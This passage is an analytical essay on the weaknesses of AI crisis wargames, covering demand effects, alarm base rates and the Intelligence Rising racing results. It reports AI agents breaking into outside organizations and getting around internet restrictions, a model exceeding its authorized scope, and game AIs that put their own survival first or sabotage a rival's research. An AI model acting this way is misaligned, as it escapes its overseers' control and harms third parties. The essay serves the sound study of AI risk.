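The length of a turn can also warn players of things that nobody in the scenario could know. A ship's radar shows an incoming attack but also helps the enemy find the ship, so a real captain has to decide when to switch it on without knowing whether missiles are on the way. The naval officer who played the computer game NAVTAG with his radars off never faced that decision, because the game switched to shorter turns when missiles were coming.

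Frank's cadets exploited the rules of their game to score points, but this officer used the workings of his to gather intelligence. Players in a crisis exercise can do the same without a computer. An official who reads that an AI company's servers are sending out unusual traffic has probably seen a hundred strange reports that month, nearly all of them harmless. A player receives perhaps six injects in an afternoon, and she knows that somebody wrote each one for a reason. She also knows that a crisis will come, because the exercise was set up to rehearse one. If it follows a published scenario, such as *AI 2027*, she may even have read what is supposed to happen next.

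Weuve and colleagues compare scenarios to stage plays, which have authors with a purpose. A play can portray a deliberate act, such as a character pulling a trigger, or an act of nature, such as the gun failing to fire. In a wargame, an apparent act of nature may be a deliberate choice by the control staff. A player who hears of a blackout is supposed to wonder what caused it, but she may instead wonder why the control staff wanted one.

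Players who suspect that the designer has planned an outcome are often right. Rubel explains that the control team sometimes decides what situation the game must reach by a certain point, then works backward to find plausible events that lead there. If an AI has to escape by turn four so that the players can practice a response, testing on turn two can't prevent it. A player who realizes this may cut the safety budget for a reason that no real executive has.

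### The same alarm in a company and in a game

A simple calculation shows how much a player's knowledge of the designer can matter. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a company has an alarm for detecting a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The alarm sounds in 90% of cases when the AI is misaligned and in 5% of cases when it is not. How much an alarm should worry people depends on how likely they thought misalignment was beforehand, which statisticians call the prior. If the prior is p, the probability of misalignment after an alarm is

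0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)).

If 1% of real systems are misaligned, a group of 1,000 contains ten misaligned systems, and nine of them set off the alarm. About 50 of the other 990 also set it off. Only nine of the roughly 59 alarms, or about 15%, are therefore genuine.

A player in an exercise about loss of control might start out 80% sure that the AI is misbehaving, because she doubts that anyone would write a scenario about a well-behaved one. Out of 1,000 such games, 720 would have a genuine alarm and 10 would have a false one, so the same alarm would make her about 99% sure.

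| Prior | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1% |
| 20% | 82% | 3% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% |
| 80% | 99% | 30% |

The player who has heard no alarm is already twice as suspicious as the real executive who has heard one. The executive would need about three independent alarms to be as sure as the player is after one.

A real executive who saw a 15% chance that the alarm was genuine would probably order more tests, call a meeting and hope for an innocent explanation. The player shuts the system down, and the report may conclude that leaders respond well to warnings, although her decision was much easier. Games can therefore understate how much leaders hesitate. A game with a single, genuine alarm also leaves out the effects of false alarms. At the real company, about five alarms in six are false, and each shutdown costs money and annoys customers.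 After the third shutdown, the staff may start to ignore the alarm.

The same reasoning makes players look cautious towards an AI but aggressive towards a rival country. In Global 2000, Blue's leaders may have found it easier to see an attack coming in Red's third annual exercise because the Naval War College presumably would not have assembled 600 people for a game in which Red went home again without attacking.

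The size of the effect depends heavily on the share of real systems that are misaligned, which people dispute. If it were 20%, an alarm would justify 82% confidence, and the player's 99% would not be far off. Someone who thinks misalignment is common therefore has less reason to worry about this artifact than someone who thinks it is rare.

### Hindsight in advance

Knowing the ending also changes which details look important. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups different endings, most of them false, and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. People who had heard an ending tended to rate it as more likely than people who had heard none did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The ending they heard also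 affected which facts in the account they considered relevant.

Players who know roughly how a scenario will end read its early details with that ending in mind. If the opening briefing at an exercise about loss of control mentions that a lab has fallen behind on security, a player will take this as the likely cause of the disaster, while her real counterpart would see it as one of 40 problems on a list.

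In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a study of why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter described what the real counterpart faces. She distinguished signals, which point to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. American intelligence had many signals, such as Tokyo's request that its consulate in Honolulu report exactly where ships lay in the harbor. But Tokyo had also asked about ships in other ports, and much of the evidence pointed to an attack somewhere else. The important signals were easy to pick out only after the attack.

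Designers write a scenario with the ending already in mind, so they include the signals and leave out most of the noise. This also saves time, which matters when busy players have given up only one afternoon. Weuve and colleagues warn that unusually complete or specific information in a scenario can fix players' attention on a particular action, whether or not it would make sense in reality. Adding three irrelevant injects to six relevant ones would help a little, but it would not recreate the months of contradictory reports that Wohlstetter studied.

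Asking players afterwards won't reveal what they would have done without the hints. Downes-Martin (2009), in *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, draws on research into intelligence failures over Iraq to argue that people cannot reliably say how they would have decided with different information, even if they are introspective and have a reason to answer accurately. A player who shut down the AI may sincerely believe that the server logs persuaded her, even though she would have dismissed the same logs at work.

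### What would make a good next scene

Players who recognize a scenario as a story may also begin to choose as storytellers, asking what would make a good plot or bring on the next scene. A player may believe that the AI is dangerous and still let it run, because shutting it down on turn two would end the story too soon. The wish for a good story therefore makes players act too late against a dangerous AI, whereas the alarm calculation implies that they will act too early.

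Control can unintentionally encourage dramatic framing. In an essay included in Weuve and colleagues' guide, Rubel describes game directors who skip a period of fictional time to reach a later phase on schedule, and so have to assume the decisions that players would have made in between. At that point, he writes, the game becomes "a sort of story told by the umpires". If a player returns from a break to find that her government has spent six months building a larger model, Control has given her a plot, and she may reasonably start to play along with it.

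The effect can also make players cautious. RAND's role-players may have avoided nuclear war partly because it would have spoiled the game, and a player who wants the story to continue could avoid an extinction on turn three for the same reason. By the last turn, there is no game left to spoil, and an extinction makes a memorable ending. Dramatic framing would therefore tend to produce restraint early and disaster late, much like the end-of-game effect. Either could explain why cooperation collapses in the last hour of an AI exercise.

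No one seems to have counted how often players choose this way, and it is probably less common among officials rehearsing their own jobs than among enthusiasts at an evening event. Organizers could test for it by preparing an interesting continuation after a shutdown, such as a lawsuit by the company or a rival that refuses to do the same, and telling players at the start that one exists. If more players then shut the AI down, some of the earlier players had been leaving it on to keep the story going.

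### Doing what the organizer seems to want

A player can also work out what result the organizer hopes for and then help to produce it. The psychologist Martin Orne raised this problem for laboratory experiments in 1962, arguing that participants want to be good subjects and so search the recruitment notice, the instructions and the researcher's manner for clues about the hypothesis. He called these clues demand characteristics. Some of his participants were so willing to comply that they added up sheets of random numbers for hours, tearing each completed sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next.

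In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) measured the problem by giving the clues deliberately. They used 11 standard tasks, including games about sharing money and taking risks, with about 19,000 online participants. They told some people that they expected participants to do more of something than usual, such as give away more money, and told others that they expected less. If the clues hidden in an ordinary experiment are weaker than these open statements, a person's natural choice should lie between the two groups' choices.

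The two groups' choices differed by only 0.13 standard deviations on average. A standard deviation measures how widely choices vary, and a shift of 0.13 would move a typical person from the middle of the range to about the 55th percentile. De Quidt and colleagues then tried a much stronger hint, telling people they would "do us a favor" by doing more, or less, than they normally would. The average difference rose to 0.6 standard deviations, which would move a typical person to about the 73rd percentile, and in one task it exceeded one standard deviation. When the same people chose first without the strong hint and then with it, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change and 5% did the opposite. At that rate, about eight of the 12 players in a crisis game would comply.

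The evidence is mixed on whether a lack of stakes makes people more obliging. Participants who made hypothetical choices responded to the hints about as much as those who made paid ones. But in a task that required effort, people responded about 3.5 times as strongly to the request for a favor when extra work earned them nothing.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found even less cause for concern. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 survey respondents. In one, which resembles a small crisis game, respondents said whether the United States should use force against a country that was developing nuclear weapons. The original researchers had found that people were less willing to attack a democracy. Across the five experiments, only 33% of respondents guessed the hypothesis on their own. Telling people the hypothesis made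 them more likely to know it but did not increase the effects that the experiments were designed to detect. When Mummolo and Peterson also promised a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis, the democracy effect increased by 14 percentage points in one group of experienced online workers, but the bonus had no detectable effect on respondents from another survey company.

A blog post, *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), relays the explanation that online respondents may not notice enough to be influenced. Mummolo and Peterson accept part of this, since many of their respondents could not pick out the hypothesis minutes after reading it. But inattention can't explain everything. The abstract of *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* reports a similar test that included laboratory participants. Strong hints never removed or reversed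 a real difference between two conditions, though they created some false differences in larger online groups. A recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that the potential impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

This evidence is strong for short tasks that people do alone at a computer, but crisis games differ in ways that probably matter. Their players are attentive, often know the organizers and spend hours in the same room with them. Mummolo and Peterson note that demand effects in laboratories come mainly from researchers' subtle cues in face-to-face contact, which online surveys avoid. A facilitator who leans forward when a player mentions a secret training run gives such a cue. Organizers may also say outright that they built the game to show the dangers of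 an AI race, which is closer to asking for a favor than to giving a faint hint.

The direction of any such effect is much harder to predict. Players in a game about the dangers of racing might guess that the designer wants them to race, to prove the point, or wants them to resist racing. If half guess one and half the other, the average could stay the same while individual choices become less realistic. Demand characteristics are a plausible source of error in AI games, but the best measurements give no reason to assume that they explain most of the racing.

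### Fighting the scenario

Some players resist the designer's plan. Rubel reports that players in very different games tend to "fight the scenario", objecting to the story, the structure of the game or the forces they have been given so that they have an excuse if they lose. If an AI escapes from a player's lab, he can blame the designer for the defeat by saying that his company would never have connected the AI to the internet.

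Players have good reasons to want this protection. Downes-Martin writes that they are usually trying to win the approval of their boss or professional community, and often to prove that their own side's favorite weapon or procedure is the best. An employee of an AI company who plays its chief executive in front of competitors has the same problem as an admiral who might lose an aircraft carrier. She may spend her turn arguing that her lab's safeguards could not fail, and the notes will then record that the company did nothing about the escape. She was defending her employer and may never have considered what to do if the safeguards failed, but a reader of the notes could mistake her inaction for recklessness.

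But some of these objections are correct. In the essay on game failures, Rubel recalls a large game between students of different war colleges, in which commanders of the American air forces kept complaining about the results of their attacks. The staff eventually discovered that the computer model gave American tactical aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night. Somebody had written that part of the model years earlier, before pilots had infrared imaging and night-vision goggles. A facilitator who had told the students to stop fighting the scenario would have left the error in the model.

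Players who notice one fault in a game may also reject parts of it that work. In another game that Rubel describes, the shared computer display sometimes used one symbol for several enemy units, and the umpires fell too far behind to show which ones Blue had destroyed. Blue's commanders did not know about either problem and decided not to trust the display at all. Unlike the NAVTAG officer, they had guessed wrongly about the game's equipment, but in both cases the players' decisions depended more on that equipment than on the enemy.

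Weuve and colleagues think resistance often comes from poor communication between staff and players. Before the first turn, organizers could ask players to list the premises they reject, correct any real mistakes and record the remaining disagreements. An objection that a player raises before she knows whether she is winning deserves more weight than one she raises after her model has escaped. Downes-Martin also suggests adding a victory condition that players explain the risks and drawbacks of their own decisions, which would give them less reason to deny that those problems exist.

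### Giving players less to work out

The most direct remedy for players who expect a crisis is to run some scenarios without one, but the table of alarms shows that many would be needed. If players know that the AI is misaligned in half the sessions, an alarm should still make them 95% sure that it is misaligned in theirs. If it is misaligned in only one session in ten, they should be 67% sure, compared with 15% in the real company. Matching the real prior would take 99 uneventful sessions for every disaster, which no sponsor would fund.

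A cheaper approach is to make the alarm less reliable. With one misaligned AI in ten sessions, an alarm that also sounds in 55% of harmless cases would leave a player about 15% sure that the AI is misaligned, which is as sure as the real executive would be. This reproduces the executive's doubt by misrepresenting the quality of the alarm, so it suits a study of how leaders act when they are unsure but not a study of whether the alarm is any good. Organizers could also put several alarms about different systems into one session, most of them false, so that players have something to do in a quiet scenario. Weuve and colleagues observe that bored players like to stir things up, so a group that waits three hours for a crisis may well create one.

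Concealing the purpose of a game is less promising. The survey results suggest that cover stories are often unnecessary, and in a crisis game they may also fail. A dozen AI specialists who are told that the game tests a communication procedure will probably form their own theory of its purpose. De Quidt and colleagues point out that when researchers hide a hypothesis, participants may act on a different guess, with unpredictable effects. If organizers mislead people from a small professional community, that community may also not believe their next briefing.

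The organizers could instead measure the effect openly, by telling half the groups that they expect players to race and the other half that they expect restraint. If both kinds of group raced equally, a wish to please would be an unlikely explanation. But each session counts roughly as a single observation, so by the usual statistical standards, detecting a shift of 0.6 standard deviations between sessions would take about 44 sessions of each kind, and detecting a shift of 0.13 would take more than 900. A more practical version would use another method from de Quidt and colleagues, who got similar results by asking the same people to choose again after a hint. At the end of a session, each player could privately repeat one important decision after hearing what the organizers supposedly expected.

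Choosing hidden facts at random works better to keep players from guessing them. Organizers can roll a die to decide whether the AI is misaligned, just as a dice roll set the values of the AI that Adler played. If they announce the odds, players don't need to guess what the designer would find interesting, and an analyst can calculate how worried the players should be after each piece of evidence. Announcing the odds also makes surprises easier to accept. Weuve and colleagues quote Perla's observation that players who know the range of possible results will attribute an unlikely one to "fortunes of war" rather than to a plot by control.

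The draw protects only the facts it decides. If a facilitator knows the result when he chooses the injects, players can infer it from his choices, as the naval officer did from the turns, so he should not learn the result until the game requires it. Chance also makes a single session less informative. Rubel describes a student board game in which a small Red force destroyed much of a larger fleet after five lucky rolls, which had a probability of about three in 10,000. A Blue player complained that it was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". One draw before play causes less trouble than a roll for every battle, but organizers still need many sessions to see how players behave under each result.

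Whichever remedy they choose, organizers can ask every player before the first turn how likely it is that the AI in this session is misaligned, and how likely that would be at a real company. The difference between the two answers roughly measures how much the player is guessing at the designer's plan. Downes-Martin recommends recording how players interpret information and which options they reject, so organizers could also ask players after each inject what they now believe and why. An answer such as "because something has to go wrong by turn four" would show that the player is reasoning from the game's design.

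## Intelligence Rising: racing in 43 games

One of the longest published records of AI crisis play contains no such answers. It covers 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game that grew out of the early CSER role-play. Companies in these sessions almost always raced one another, and no team that was about to release the most powerful kind of AI chose to wait. The people who ran the sessions have described the rules in some detail, so we can ask which of them would have led a sensible player to race.

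### Two years in half an hour

Players usually sit in four teams of two or three. Two teams are the governments of the United States and China, and the others are technology companies, typically one from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. According to CSER, a session lasts about four hours and each turn covers two fictional years. The game's introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, list four to six turns of about 30 minutes each, so a minute of play covers more than three weeks of fictional time. On the first turn, teams get ten minutes to settle into their roles, agree on a strategy and choose their opening moves.

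A team takes two policy actions per turn, at least one of them in public. These can be almost anything, from taxing a company to blockading Taiwan. The team draws on four resources: soft power (influence), hard power (armed force), cyber power and a budget. The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice to decide what happens, and each five or six counts as a success.

Research works separately. Each team has some "AI talent", which stands for researchers, data and computing power, and must assign all of it every turn. Talent moves the team along a technology tree, a chart of which inventions unlock others. The highest of its four levels is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

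A team wins if it safely develops this top level of AI, or if one of its four resources stays at least three points ahead of every other team's for a full turn. Everyone loses if anyone develops the top level without enough safety work, or if global stability, which starts at seven out of ten, falls to zero.

### What the facilitators saw

In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) describe almost 200 hours of games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. When research was public, the companies nearly always began to race, poaching one another's researchers and competing to be first with each advance. In most games, the governments joined in by funding or protecting a company on their own side. In a large minority, they raced directly, which often required taking over a company.

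The companies also spent a good deal of time persuading governments, including the rival government, that safety mattered, while putting most of their talent into more powerful AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* quotes an earlier version of the paper on "firms emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally". As the top level came within reach, companies hurried to fill the gaps in their safety research or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly told the team about to release the AI that it could wait, but none of these teams did.

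In quite a few games, the runner-up, usually a government and its company acting together, attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Most attacks seem to have begun with hacking, but some games ended in open war and a few in the use of nuclear weapons. Theft of model weights (the files that contain a trained AI system) or secret research methods was among the most common events. It often surprised a team late in the game, when there was little time to recover.

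Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one party with a lot of talent defected.

In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. Some groups paused development before reaching the top level, which frequently led to a better ending. Players on the Chinese team tended to prioritize safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the pauses "perhaps less realistic", but they don't explain why a pause would be less realistic than a nuclear strike.

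### Three people's memories

These findings come from a structured elicitation, a procedure for collecting and combining what people believe. Alexander Saeri, the fourth author, who had not run any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators a summary of the notes from their own sessions. Each facilitator then listed answers to three questions, including one about recurring storylines and behaviors. The three then grouped all their answers on a virtual board and discussed them.

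This is more careful than asking three people to recall the games informally, but the material still comes mostly from memory. The facilitators had filled in a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games. For the other 26, they relied on recollection and, in some cases, a report written for the client. A few of the games were almost four years old. Words such as "most" and "quite a few" are therefore not based on counts, and I expect the facilitators to remember a nuclear exchange better than an uneventful, successful treaty.

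The three facilitators' agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be, because they had designed the game together and regularly shared lessons from their sessions. They also ruled on players' actions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this let the facilitators push stories in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly. The paper adds that the three are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and that players have tended to be young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to build and run their own games for comparison.

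The claim that nobody delayed a release is more reliable than the rest, because a team that stopped at the last step would have been a striking exception that the facilitators would probably have remembered. If about 40 teams faced the choice independently, a true delay rate much above 7% would very likely have produced at least one delay. That rate is for people playing this game and can't yet be applied to companies.

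Axios reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, but these recollections are too weak as evidence to validate it. The facilitators write that running the game has made them significantly more worried about an AI race leading to war. Levine had warned at RAND that people may come to find a scenario probable because they have played it.

CSER describes surveys of players before and after the exercise and promises publications based on them, but none seems to have appeared. The surveys would mainly show whether the game changes players' beliefs about AI. They would be less useful for predicting whether someone who released a dangerous model in the game would do so in a real job.

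### A race written into the rules

The game's design makes competition the easiest feature of play to find. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Companies did outpace governments in most games, but this result partly reflects that assumption. A government has two policy actions on the last turn, as on the first, while a successful company has gathered more talent and moves faster. Well-informed government players could therefore fall behind without playing badly. The games do suggest that players seldom use their early turns to prevent this, though they had only a few minutes to work out how.

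The talent rule pushes in the same direction. A team can assign its talent to safety projects but cannot leave it idle, so it saves nothing by holding back. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reports that in almost all games of an earlier version, players kept pursuing more advanced AI with everything they could spare, even when the benefits were unclear and previous advances had proved risky. Real companies also like to keep their researchers busy, but they have to pay them, and a board can decide that the next model isn't worth the money.

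Then there are the victory conditions. A world that stays peaceful and never builds the top level of AI has no winner unless some team gets far ahead in another resource. Suppose that a team on its last turn values a win at 1, an ending without a winner at 0 and a catastrophe at −L. If s is the chance that its AI is safe, releasing it is worth s − (1 − s)L on average. That is better than waiting when

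s > L/(1 + L).

A player who regards every way of not winning as equally bad has an L of zero, and should release the AI however dangerous it is. If she thinks a catastrophe is as bad as a win is good, L is 1 and she needs more than a 50% chance that the AI is safe. At a real company she might consider a catastrophe at least 99 times as bad as a win is good, and would then need more than 99%. The same player could therefore reasonably release a model with a 60% chance of being safe in the game and refuse to release one with a 95% chance at work.

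Waiting no longer avoids the risk if the other company will release its own risky AI unless she goes first. Suppose the rival's system has a 70% chance of being safe. Even with an L of 99, she should go ahead if her own system's chance is above about 69%. An executive with everything at stake could reason the same way, so some of the racing may well come from the situation rather than from its being a game.

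But the argument works only if going first stops the rival. In Intelligence Rising, several teams often reach the top level on the final turn. The facilitator rolls separately for each system's safety, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a catastrophe. If two systems each have a 70% chance of being safe, there is only a 49% chance that both are. When a rival is releasing one of them, a player who releases the other gains a 49% chance of winning but raises the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 51%. This is a good bet only if she thinks a catastrophe is less than about 2.3 times as bad as a win is good. A player who takes it is probably focused on winning or hasn't worked out the odds.

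The same rules encourage teams to attack the leader. A team that gets three points ahead in cyber power wins if it keeps that lead for a full turn, so the others have one turn to cut the lead. They may also have unspent hard and cyber power that will be worthless when the session ends. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the victory conditions as a relevant mechanic for both the attacks on front-runners and the late rush for the top level in their table of recurring behavior. A real government might attack because it fears permanent domination, and the games can illustrate that motive, but their rules probably exaggerate how often it would attack.

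Frank's comparison of cadets with and without points would work here too. Organizers could run half the sessions without victory conditions and let teams in those sessions leave talent unused. If companies still raced as hard, those rules would not explain the racing.

### Missing courts, long turns and a visible ending

The game has some penalties. American teams face an election every two turns, and the facilitator decides the result by rolling dice and considering events such as unemployment. Global stability falls as the harms from AI accumulate, typically to two or three by the fourth turn. Players can all see the number and know that zero means defeat, which should make them more cautious. But all four teams share the damage, while the team that caused it keeps the new product and the income.

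Companies seem to face much less legal and political opposition than the government does. When the US government tries to nationalize a company, the facilitator may ask for an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power to represent the company's lawsuits. The published examples include no comparable roll for a board that dismisses a reckless chief executive or for customers who sue. The law therefore appears mainly as an obstacle to restraining companies. That would make company teams bolder, and it makes the government look weaker than it would if prosecutors and regulators acted on their own.

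A two-year turn affects racing and cooperation differently. A company commits its researchers for the whole period, which leaves even less room for a cautious, staged release than a three-month turn does. Avin and colleagues also saw players overwhelmed by the number of research options. Some chose at random and others took the first acceptable option. Either choice would look like deliberate haste in a summary of the game.

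The time limit hurts agreements more. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the best endings come from years of building trust followed by a treaty with strict verification. The game compresses two years of diplomacy into half an hour, part of which teams must spend on research and other business. Rivals who start negotiating only at the end usually run out of time before they reach a satisfactory deal. Real negotiators run out of time too, but they have staff, drafts and previous treaties to help them. The format probably makes agreements harder to reach than they are in reality, but also easier to put into effect, since no legislature has to ratify them.

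Players can also anticipate the ending, because the slides give the expected number of turns and the top level of technology is the natural finish. Many hastily drafted agreements broke down "in the closing minutes", as one would expect when nobody can retaliate afterwards. The facilitator's secret question about compliance may have added to the defections by presenting betrayal as a standard option. But companies began competing for talent and discoveries long before the last turn, so a known ending can't explain much of the race between them.

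It could explain why players refused to delay a release. A company that waits can usually test for another six months and then decide again, but a player who waits on the last turn will never find out what her AI would have done. Even groups that had kept a treaty and done thorough safety work typically had to roll a die to learn how the story ended, and I suspect most people want to see that roll after four hours of play.

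### Players who already feared the outcome

Ignorance of the danger probably doesn't explain the racing. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who were working in AI development or governance or training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about catastrophic AI. Players also know from the rules that an unsafe system at the top level means defeat, whereas a real executive may doubt that her model could destroy anything.

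Knowing the game's theme could have made these players either more or less careful than real executives, at least about the final release. Players who wanted to give the organizers the virtuous answer could have accepted the offer to wait. Nobody did, which is some evidence against that motive. But the game's stated purpose includes raising awareness of catastrophic risks, so some players may have thought the organizers wanted a disaster.

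The instructions to portray a role are harder still to assess. In the early version, Avin and colleagues told players to pursue the role's goals while being realistic but "not overly conservative". As a rule of thumb, one action in ten was to be one the player thought only 10% likely. With four teams each taking two policy actions per turn for five turns, that makes about four unlikely actions per game. The instruction has some basis, since unlikely things do happen. But one surprise attack can change everything that follows, and a reader of the notes wouldn't know that the player had chosen it to meet a quota.

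Players generally portrayed AI companies as more irresponsible than either government, and China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States. Most players were American or European, and they were visibly less comfortable playing Chinese leaders. Even US citizens had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that confidence in a portrayal may have nothing to do with its accuracy. The players may have shared the assumption that companies are greedy and the Chinese state is prudent, in which case the 43 games would not be independent evidence of how real companies and governments behave.

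Role-play has some support as a forecasting method. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting how conflicts turn out. Experts and novices did badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position, but groups that acted out the roles together predicted the real decisions much more accurately. This supports using interactive role-play to explore an AI race. It gives weaker support to the details of how the race unfolds in this game, because there has been no completed race to radically transformative AI to compare the players' decisions with.

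The facilitators also noticed that when players portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically, the race more often led to negotiations near the end. Those negotiations mostly failed, and the facilitators relied on their own judgment of what was realistic. Still, the observation suggests that more realistic portrayals would change how the race unfolds.

### Companies and governments since the games

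The last of these games took place in July 2024, so what companies have done since then offers a check on them, but only a rough one, because the game left out OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that matter most here. Its American company was Alphabet or Microsoft. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list among the game's limitations that small startups, as OpenAI and Anthropic once were, ended up producing the best AI.

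Some of what followed looks like the games. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, compared the four companies' plans with the $410 billion they had invested the year before. The companies are certainly in a hurry, but a budget for data centers doesn't show that anyone gave up safety for speed.

Anthropic's change of policy is a closer parallel. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A player reasons the same way when she keeps going because her rival won't stop. But Anthropic changed its rules in public, whereas companies in the games tended to promise one thing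 and secretly do another.

Later that year, both companies paused some of their training. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its own models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

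OpenAI went further in September, pausing other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Reuters relayed this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

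Executives called for a slower pace as well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, though he said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Such statements are poor evidence against the games' results, because companies in the games also talked to governments about safety at length and kept racing. A pause that delays a product is stronger evidence, because the company gives something up.

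President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). But in the same month, he and China's president agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). Both the promise and the agreement would fit into the middle turns of Intelligence Rising.

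The decision to shelve the release differed from the one players faced in the games, where nobody ever waited. OpenAI was already selling an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, and could release a successor later, whereas the players were deciding about the last technology in the game, often on the last turn. The real pauses also followed break-ins with outside victims and possible investigations. Avin and colleagues had found that players also became more willing to cooperate after a major accident, so restraint after an incident is consistent with the games.

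The pauses were also partial. At the game's pace, two weeks pass in about 35 seconds, so a team that paused some of its training for that long would appear in the notes as having raced for the whole turn. The notes from Intelligence Rising could therefore leave out much of the restraint that companies have shown, but over two years the companies could still behave as the players did.

So the events of 2026 don't show whether the racing in the games is realistic. A better test would be whether a company with a close rival and no recent accident gives up months of progress because its own tests look bad. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest case, since internal tests prompted it, but it came at the end of a summer of break-ins.

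## Two loss-of-control exercises: AI Futures and RAND

Intelligence Rising rewards whoever reaches the most powerful AI first. Two other exercises have no published victory conditions. Both deal with loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, participants play rival governments and companies, and one person plays the AI. In RAND's, they play a single government committee that meets after an AI has escaped. The formats differ in almost every feature that might produce an artifact, so a reckless choice that appeared in both would be hard to attribute to a rival team or the wish to win.

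### A race already under way

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the group has run its exercise, which takes eight to 14 people, more than 30 times. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Play starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. Both sides are using the AI to speed up their research.

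The organizers start there because they consider it the last point in their scenario that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. They think governments are unlikely to intervene before then, and that major governments will consider extreme moves afterwards. This is a reasonable choice for a forecasting group, but it means that players never decide whether to start a race, only how to run one already under way or whether to try to stop it.

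*AI 2027* drew on more than a dozen earlier tabletop exercises, so later groups start from a scenario that earlier groups helped shape. If the early players exaggerated how hard companies and governments would race, some of that exaggeration may now be part of the briefing, and another 30 sessions using the same briefing would not reveal it.

Most sessions end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The AI Futures Project reports cyberattacks in every session, an invasion of Taiwan in some and a world war in a few. Governments sometimes do so little that the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some games and not in others. These are the impressions of the organizers, who have not published a count.

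In the session Adler joined, he played the AI. The dice determined that it was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if the two conflicted, and he was told to pursue those goals. Playing to win is nearly the same as portraying the character in this role, because an AI with its own goals would presumably try to achieve them, but the two can be very different for a player in the role of president.

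Adler also points out that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. A human player therefore understates what the AI could do, unless the facilitator compensates by letting mediocre plans succeed. In that case, how dangerous the AI is in the game depends heavily on how dangerous the facilitator thinks such systems are.

Some AI players decline to speed up AI development. In one session, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build more capable successors because they didn't expect to be able to control them. In another, the American AI stopped contributing to research until people it trusted were running the company, though it was willing to sabotage China's program. These refusals are weak evidence about AI because they reflect how people imagine an AI would reason, but they show that the format lets a player refuse to race.

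### Caution written into the role

One participant has played two variants of the exercise that changed who was cautious. In the first, the president of the United States was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the organizers expect a president to be in reality. The president led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both a catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable. The other human players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act, and the AIs won easily.

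The first player portrayed a president who wanted a pause because the role description called for one. In the second variant, the Americans raced because the people playing them thought that real Americans would. We can't infer from either choice what the players would have done if they had really held those posts, or conclude that American leaders can stop a race if they stay calm.

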